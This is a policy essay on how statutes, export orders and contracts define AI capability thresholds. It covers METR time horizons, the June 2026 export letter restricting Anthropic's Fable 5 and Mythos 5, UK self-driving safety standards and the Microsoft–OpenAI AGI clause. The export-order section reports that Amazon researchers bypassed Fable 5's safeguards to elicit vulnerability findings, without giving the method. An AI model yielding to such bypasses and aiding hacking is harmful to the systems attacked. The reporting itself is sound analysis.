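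The most serious objection to using the index, at least for the executive order, is that it measures general ability rather than hacking ability. A model trained specifically to break into computers could have a modest index value. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* criticises the use of a single scale and estimates four separate skills instead. Epoch AI itself publishes separate values for software engineering and mathematics, and a regulator could use the same method to build an index from hacking tests alone.

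Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch AI owns the index independently and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation. But a legislature that adopted the index would still let a private group's choice of benchmarks affect which companies have legal duties.

### METR's time horizon

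METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in hours of human work. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model and finds the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a model succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes the two-hour tasks in minutes.

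Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, so METR can keep extending the scale as long as it can find longer tasks. Early in 2026, it nearly ran out of sufficiently long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. A legal threshold of 10 or 50 hours would have fallen within the interval, so officials could not have confidently determined whether the model was above or below it.

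METR has since added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, if only the best model exceeds a ceiling in January, a model with a tenth of the leader's time horizon could exceed it by the following January.

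The tasks are mostly in software, and the results don't carry over well to work that requires judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people who share METR's graph imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A contract that required "a time horizon of at least 20 hours" could repeat this mistake, since the figure is weak evidence of how well a model summarises patient records.

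The 50% success rate suits rules about hacking better than rules about hospital use, because a hacker who can try again may need only one success, while a hospital can't use a system that fails half the time. To cap cyber capability, a regulator could measure a time horizon on hacking tasks alone and set the limit at, say, attacks that take an expert a week. A legislator could understand that threshold without knowing the underlying benchmarks.

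### Who should maintain the definition

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. CAISI would consult companies, write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks that frontier AI laws address, and update it regularly. States could then use the same definition instead of adopting different ones.

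CAISI has relevant experience: it has published evaluations of DeepSeek's models that identified security weaknesses. But the work would take a lot of expert time. Timing three experts on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours, for example, would require 12,000 hours, or about six years of work for one person, before CAISI tested any models. It would have to repeat much of this when the tasks became too easy for newer models. That would be a large job for a unit the size of the European Commission's, which has 36 people.

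CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Within days of the executive order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the White House a letter asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). An administration that can stop CAISI from publishing results can probably also influence where CAISI sets a threshold. There is a different risk in consulting AI companies, which know the most about their models but have an interest in which ones the definition covers.

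The Federation of American Scientists suggests using outside assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for the classified test. These assessors work for the government under long-term contracts and don't rely on AI developers for funding, which would protect the test from industry pressure. They would offer less protection from political pressure because their contracts are with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

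Congress could reduce the political risk by requiring CAISI to publish its definition, the evidence for it and the reasons for each change. The published definition could also serve as De Mooy's public screen, followed by the NSA's test. Developers would know when to expect a review, and outsiders could at least check whether the screen was selecting models sensibly.

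## The June 2026 export order on two named models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by name, without waiting for the classified test that US agencies had begun work on ten days earlier. Naming the models was quick, but it didn't explain well why they were restricted.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

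The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign person anywhere, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both products for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

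On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because officials could list its users, which nobody could have done for Fable 5.

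### A letter instead of a regulation

Commerce used an "is informed" letter. The export regulations let its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published proposal or public comment. The bureau had already used such letters to stop chip sales to China.

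According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

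It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

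*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two narrower readings of the law. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the fault. A control on dangerous answers is also arguable, since the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That reading would justify blocking the dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

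Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order six days after MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported the case. The withdrawal left a court little reason to settle the question. The bureau's November rule on data centres avoids the difficulty because it controls the supply of chips, not access to a model.

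### Two accounts of the fault

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the product. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's response had destroyed trust. Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, did such assessments.

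Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Government testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

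### What the order missed

Anthropic ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic listed could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Foreign nationals could still use all of them. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

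In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the ability was unique to one model and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They were right to ask, because Anthropic chose and ran its own tests and had an obvious interest in the result.

Even if the results are correct, how much the order missed depends on its purpose. If Commerce wanted to stop foreigners from getting the help described in Amazon's report, the order missed at least eight models and did almost nothing. But Commerce may have been worried about the much stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. In that case, a minor bypass was a warning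 that a serious one might follow, and Haiku 4.5 was irrelevant because it had no such abilities to expose. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, though it expected that somebody eventually would.

This second rationale is reasonable and would explain why Commerce left GPT-5.5 out of the order. However, Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, and other developers could not infer the reason from two names. A company about to release a model with strong hacking abilities in July 2026 could not tell whether to worry about those abilities, the model's safeguards or its own relations with the White House.

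The order was also far too broad if the concern was either kind of hacking. It stopped foreigners, and in practice Americans too, from using Fable 5 even for tasks like translating a letter.

### What a name covers

The phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" has no version number, although Anthropic and most reporters described an order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Taken literally, the phrase covers the whole family, including any successor that keeps the name. On 26 June, Lutnick referred more specifically to "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

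Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, within 12 weeks of the order. Fable 5.2 has since followed. An order limited to Fable 5 would arguably have missed the improved Fable 5.1, whereas an order on all Fable models would have covered it even if Anthropic had completely fixed the fault.

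Neither wording clearly covers the same model under a new name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with two names, and Anthropic could have sold another configuration under a third. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by identifying a model by its training run instead of its name. In June the gap was mostly theoretical, since Lutnick could have quickly sent another letter.

Customers also reach Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to check their model names, aliases and routing rules, because an internal tool might send requests to a restricted model without the user knowing. Software that automatically adopts the latest model is especially risky. People who choose Fable 5 also sometimes get a different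 model, because Opus 4.8 answers requests that the new filter blocks.

Fine-tuned copies caused no visible trouble because Anthropic had not published the weights and could cut off access. A letter to the developer of an open model would not stop people from retraining and renaming copies they already had.

The letter that lifted the controls repeated the phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so it didn't settle any of this. Lutnick instead dealt with later models through Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Commerce doesn't appear to have said publicly how these terms applied to versions 5.1 and 5.2.

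### The case for naming

Naming models is easy to defend as an emergency measure. Commerce acted three days after the release, when it had no agreed test of hacking ability and no compute threshold that would have helped. Because the letter named the models, Anthropic knew immediately which products to switch off, and OpenAI knew that GPT-5.5 wasn't covered.

Naming a model can also let a rule target a fault that the usual measures of capability would miss. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they have the same training compute and would have the same hacking ability without any safeguards. A rule based on either measure would treat them alike. Lutnick could release one and hold back the other because he could name them separately.

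Car regulators can recall a model with faulty brakes without first writing a general theory of brakes. Much of the June episode was similar, since Anthropic changed the allegedly faulty part and the government let the product return. But a proper recall starts with a verified defect that the regulator describes in public, and it extends to other cars with the same brakes. Anthropic disputed the defect, Lutnick didn't describe it publicly, and no other developer is known to have received a similar letter. Spencer Fane adds that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal.

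Commerce could have acted just as quickly and corrected these faults afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features of concern, it could publish them in a holding category of the export control list, so that every developer can see what triggers a restriction. The order naming the two models would then be a stopgap. Kessler showed little enthusiasm for this kind of approach, telling the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models if they ignored the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. Fear of another letter may well make developers cooperate, but they still wouldn't know which features to avoid when building a model.

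RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that the cut-off showed allied users how quickly they could lose an American model, and may push countries towards open models, including Chinese ones. The US government has the least power to cut off access to open models.

### Naming the supplier

A drafter who is tired of chasing new versions can name the company instead. Taken literally, three possible wordings would cover different things:

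| Model | "Claude Fable 5" | "The Fable models" | "Anthropic's models" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through Google Cloud | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fable 5.1 | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| The same model under a new name | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| GPT-5.5 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A rule that names a supplier still applies after each new release, but the name is a bad proxy for ability because it covers the company's weakest models and none of its rivals' strongest. Naming the supplier can work well when the concern is the supplier itself, such as where it sends users' data or whether it might tamper with its product.

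Government bans on DeepSeek are mostly of this kind. In February 2025, Australia directed federal bodies to remove the company's products and services from their systems, citing security risks. But DeepSeek also publishes model weights, and Microsoft had begun offering its R1 model on Microsoft's cloud a few days earlier. Later that month, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. Running a copy on an American server avoids the concern that DeepSeek's app sends data to China, but if the original weights have a hidden flaw, R1 1776 may have it too, even though its name doesn't mention DeepSeek. A ban needs to specify whether it covers the company's services, its weights or both.

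The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows how easily a government can use naming a supplier to punish it. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late February and early March 2026, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

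One designation relied on a defence procurement statute, section 3252 of title 10. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it unlawful on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process before designating it. She also noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic despite portraying the company as a saboteur.

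The other designation, under section 4713 of title 41, is still in force. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argued in November that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

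## Human performance as the yardstick in self-driving law and the AGI clause

Because a supplier's name is a poor guide to how well its products work, a drafter who cares about performance can compare the product with people instead. People's abilities change slowly, so the comparison should stay usable through many releases. British law uses such a comparison to set a minimum standard for self-driving cars. Microsoft and OpenAI put one in a contract, under which some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. British officials are still turning their comparison into a test, and the two companies appear to have given up on theirs.

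### The British self-driving test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself on British roads without a person monitoring it. The vehicle must satisfy the self-driving test, which requires that its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using a feature, and that the feature can do this safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

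The transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding what is acceptable. The statement supplies the detail, according to the Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2024). Its principles must aim for authorised vehicles to reach a safety level "equivalent to, or higher than" what careful and competent human drivers achieve, and for British roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. As in signature law, the legislature specified a function and left officials to work out how to check it.

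SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that an authorisation identifies the self-driving feature and its mode of operation. Some features need a "user in charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, must ensure that the vehicle continues to satisfy the test. If the vehicle needs no user in charge, an operator also handles matters such as breakdowns, according to the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Regulators can demand data and impose penalties, and the transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how the whole fleet performs.

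Little of this is in operation yet. The government plans to complete the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027. It published draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and doesn't appear to have published a final version. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft principles in September. For now, companies can run trials and pilots.

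The self-driving test measures only whether a vehicle drives well enough. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion, accessibility and passengers' personal safety as further criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in the city. The test is easier to apply because it leaves those criteria out.

### From a human standard to ten principles

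The law reform bodies that designed the scheme considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about the rest. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low, and others doubted that the cars could meet it.

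None of these consultations has produced a clear definition of a careful and competent driver. People asked to describe one talk about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and slowing down in bad weather, and rarely mention crash rates. The draft therefore consists of ten principles, most of which describe behaviour. For example, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic laws, stay under control, drive predictably, respond to emergency services and operate only within the limits of its design.

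Assessors can use simulations, test tracks and public roads to check how a car behaves before it has driven many miles. British driving examiners have helped adapt their assessment framework for automated vehicles. For one type of system, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver more exactly, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The weak point in the government's reasoning is the inference that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A human driving test relies on roughly the same inference, but an examiner who watches a learner for less than an hour can assume a great deal about how people see and think. A car might handle every junction on the test route perfectly and then fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The government accepts in its consultation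 that automated vehicles may introduce different risks. Crash data from real roads would be much better evidence of safety, if there were enough of it.

### How many miles it takes

Britain has roughly one road death for every 200 million miles driven. If a company's cars were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance that they would drive a given distance without a death is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−miles ÷ 200 million)

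At 600 million miles this is e^(−3), or about 5%. The company would therefore need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are safer than the average. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 950 million miles.

A company whose cars are safer than people but still kill someone occasionally may need much longer, because it has to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Let r be the true reduction, so that r = 0.2 for cars that cause 20% fewer deaths. The cars must drive far enough for human drivers to have caused about this many deaths:

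deaths = ((1.645 + 0.84 × √(1 − r)) ÷ r)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of proving a real improvement. The formula is approximate for small numbers and assumes that officials know the human rate exactly. It works equally well for injury crashes, which are far more common. The last column of the table assumes that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles.

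| True reduction | Events with human drivers | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144 | 29 billion | 144 million |
| 50% | 20 | 4 billion | 20 million |
| 82% | 6 | 1.2 billion | 6 million |

The American company Waymo has the best record to compare with these numbers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If those drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have had 270, and Waymo's cars about 49. Chance could plausibly move Waymo's figure by 14 in either direction, which would put the true reduction between 77% and 87%, so chance can't explain the gap.

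Even if self-driving cars caused no deaths in 270 million miles, that would be weak evidence that they cause fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the British rate, human drivers would cause between one and two deaths on average over that distance, and self-driving cars that were no safer would have a 26% chance of causing none.

The British government rejected a numerical target partly because it doesn't expect British fleets to be large enough in the short to medium term to produce statistically significant results. Officials also have to decide on authorisation before the cars have driven the miles needed for crash figures. And the count may never be complete, because companies keep changing the software, as Waymo did during those 270 million miles. A regulator could miss a dangerous change if it ignored these updates, but it would have to restart the count from zero if it treated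 each major update as a new driver.

### Which human, and whose data

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't directly show whether its cars would meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because ordinary crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose the comparable human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, so that Waymo's cars have 18. If careful and competent drivers would have 50, Waymo's cars still have 64% fewer. If they would have 20, Waymo's cars have only 10% fewer, and if they would have fewer than 18, Waymo's cars fail the standard. There is no agreed figure for careful and competent drivers, because police don't record how competent a driver usually is. According to *Automated vehicles*, one operator compares its system with a model of an "ideal" driver who never gets tired or distracted, but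 the result then depends on the model.

The human benchmark also depends on place. American roads have more than twice as many deaths per mile as British ones, so a car that is much safer than American drivers could be only slightly safer than British drivers. The tenth draft principle addresses both problems by requiring any comparison with people to use comparable places and circumstances, and to sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The rule is sensible, but data for it will be hard to find. The government concedes that its collision statistics may not cover the full range of crashes and that some police forces have had problems recording them.

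An average can also hide harm to particular groups. If a fleet prevented 100 injuries to car passengers but caused ten more to cyclists, the total would improve. Under the draft, however, the transport secretary is to consider whether a vehicle disproportionately increases the risk to any group. Waymo's earlier figures, for 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, were reassuring on this point, with 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists.

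All these figures come from Waymo and describe its own cars. Crashes are harder to hide than Volkswagen's excess emissions were, because another driver or an insurer is usually involved, and peer reviewers checked the earlier study. Research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, but Waymo supplied data for that too. British regulators will be able to require data from companies, which should let them choose the comparison themselves. Using that power would improve the standard more than consulting again on its wording.

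If the industry does as well as Waymo, every car will eventually meet the minimum standard easily, and the standard will have the same problem as the fence statutes did after barbed wire. Some respondents already wanted a higher one, but the government replied that nobody has defined a measurable standard above careful and competent, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits. Both are good reasons to start with the lower standard. They will weaken as data accumulate, and the Act's phrase "or higher than" leaves room to raise the standard.

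### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in the company in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the resulting clause as one that would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

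It is hard to tell when a system meets the charter's definition. Suppose desk work earns 60% of wages and physical work 40%, and an AI system outperforms people at 80% of the desk work and none of the physical work. Weighted by wages, it outperforms them at 0.6 × 80% = 48% of economically valuable work, which is less than half, so it isn't AGI. If only desk work counts, the figure is 80% and the system qualifies. The answer could also change if the comparison were with the best worker in each field instead of a typical one, or if the AI cost more than the person. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) describes OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive" tasks, done as well as a human or better. That wording excludes physical work and lowers the standard from beating people to equalling them.

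For years OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. It had a reason to say so early, because a declaration could free it from obligations to Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would call an impressive new model AGI to escape those obligations. Microsoft benefited from a later declaration because it would keep its rights longer.

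In 2023, the companies reportedly tried to make the trigger more concrete. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the agreement kept the comparison with human work but added that the systems must generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Another account of the same documents refers to systems with the "ability" to generate those profits, which would leave room to dispute whether a system had met the requirement before it earned the money.

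The profit test was easier to apply than the charter's because accountants can measure profits. It also suited Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But profit is a poor proxy for ability. A company could earn $100 billion from advertisements beside a mediocre chatbot, while a highly capable system might lose money because competitors offered something similar for less.

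### The expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). This protected Microsoft against a premature claim. OpenAI still controlled the timing, since the panel would begin its work only after OpenAI declared AGI.

The new agreement also made less depend on the answer, as the table shows. The last column comes from the amendment Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April.

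| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI, with payment spread over a longer period | Through 2030, whatever the technology, up to a total cap |

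The October agreement also contained a compute-based definition. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. The companies chose a calculable limit for the development stage and kept the functional test for the final decision.

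Microsoft and OpenAI did not explain how the panel would make that decision. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they disclosed neither its members nor its criteria, and that their chief executives showed in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI. The unpublished contract may have been more precise, and in February 2026 the companies said that its definition and procedure were unchanged. But if the experts had only the charter's sentence to work with, then even though they were independent, they would have had to decide for themselves whether it covered all work or only desk work, and whether to compare AI with typical workers or the best ones. Each choice could have changed who got the money.

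The panel apparently never had to rule. Under the April amendment, payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes this to mean that the AGI condition is gone, as does Willison.

The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also avoided deciding what AGI means. Musk, a co-founder, sued the company for allegedly betraying its charitable mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported at the end of the trial that AGI had been ever-present but hardly discussed directly. The judge told jurors that this wasn't a technical case and treated it as a dispute about broken promises. A court can do that when the claim is about a company's conduct, but it would have found it much harder to avoid defining AGI if Microsoft had sued over a false declaration that AGI had been reached.

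### When a comparison with people can work

"Careful and competent" is nearly as vague as "most economically valuable work", so vagueness alone doesn't explain why only the driving comparison survived. Driving is a single task, and people broadly agree on what bad driving looks like. Officials can test individual driving behaviours separately, then check their judgment against crashes. If they authorise a car that turns out to be dangerous, regulators can act on the new evidence. The AGI clause covered most of the economy and had no comparable record of results. A single declaration, once verified, would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, and later evidence was unlikely to restore it.

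The transport secretary isn't a neutral judge either, because the government openly wants self-driving cars on the road soon. But the secretary has to apply published principles and report on the results every year, so outsiders can spot and challenge a bad decision. They could not have done this with a panel whose members and criteria were secret.

Some comparisons with people fall between self-driving law and the AGI clause. METR's time horizons use a fixed set of tasks, so they are easier to apply than the AGI clause but cover less than it was meant to. The hospital buying software to summarise patient records could require summaries "at least as complete as a careful doctor's". It would then need to know how often careful doctors leave something out. If they miss an allergy in one summary out of 100, the software would have to summarise 300 records without missing an allergy, by the same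 calculation used for road deaths (3 × 100). The hospital could run that test in a week and repeat it after every update, provided its records include enough patients with allergies and somebody other than the supplier marks the results.

For a broad ability, a panel of experts may be the best judge a contract can name. The parties should agree on who appoints the experts, which people the system will be compared with, what tasks count and how sure the experts must be, before either side knows which answer it will want. A final date also limits the damage if the experts can't agree. The October 2025 agreement set a final date of 2030 for research rights. Six months later, the companies made the revenue share run through the same year without any test of AGI.

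## Capability floors in government AI contracts

When a public hospital buys software to summarise patient records, purchasing law usually requires it to describe what it needs and let suppliers compete, rather than order a particular model such as GPT-5.5. The description must serve as a capability floor for the whole contract, even if the supplier replaces the model several times.

### Brand name or equal

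American federal officials can name a product by asking for "brand name or equal". Under the regulation on *Use of brand name or equal purchase descriptions*, they should preferably write specifications based on performance, which encourage suppliers to propose something new, but they may name a brand if they also list the "salient" characteristics that an equal product must have. For example, an official could name a printer and list 40 pages a minute, two-sided printing and a capacity of 10,000 pages a month. As SmallGovCon's *Back to Basics* explains, the agency must then consider other brands with the same characteristics, even if it wants the one it named.

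European rules are similar. Under EU Directive 2014/24, a buyer may generally name a make only if it can't otherwise describe its needs precisely enough, and must then add the words "or equivalent". The UK's Procurement Act 2023 allows a brand name only where the buyer considers one necessary to make its requirements understood, and protects tenders that demonstrate equivalent quality or performance.

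Asking for a named brand "or equal" works for printers because a few numbers describe most of what a buyer cares about. An official who asks for "GPT-5.5 or equal" can list the price, the languages and the longest document the model must accept, but a much weaker model might match GPT-5.5 on all of these. The official probably chose GPT-5.5 because it does many different tasks well, and a rival of the same overall quality will be better at some and worse at others. Suppose the official lists GPT-5.5's scores on ten tests as the salient characteristics. If an equally good rival has an even chance of matching each score, and the tests are independent, its chance of matching all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so the list in effect requires GPT-5.5.

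A better list would contain the few results the hospital needs, at the level it needs them, regardless of GPT-5.5's scores. Under the standard provision, *Brand Name or Equal* (1999), a bidder identifies its product by brand and model number, and the official judges it mainly from the information in the offer. A printer's data sheet is good evidence of how fast it prints, but a developer's published benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well its model summarises this hospital's records, so the official would also have to test the products.

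The provision also covers "equal" products from the manufacturer of the named brand. OpenAI could offer a later model as the equal of GPT-5.5, but that model would have to meet the listed characteristics like any other product. This approach is safer than asking for "GPT-5.5 or its successor", which lets OpenAI decide what qualifies.

However, the comparison happens when suppliers bid, so the contract needs separate terms for models that arrive later. In the EU, a buyer that substantially changes a contract may have to hold a new tender unless the original documents contained a clear clause allowing the change. The hospital should therefore write its procedure for replacing the model before it invites bids.

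### The newest model within 30 days

The US military has adopted a floor based on how recently a model was released rather than on a list of characteristics. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told its chief digital and AI office to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

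The rule defines the floor by recency. Like a best-performer target, the floor moves without anyone revising it, but it depends on release dates instead of measured ability. Officials can check a release date in a minute. The rule also addresses slow approval. If approval took 11 months and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, staff would receive models with about an eighth of the time horizon of the newest ones.

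But the newest model isn't always the most capable, because developers often release a small, cheap model after a large one. The strongest model may also never trigger the rule. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, so there was no public release to start the 30-day count.

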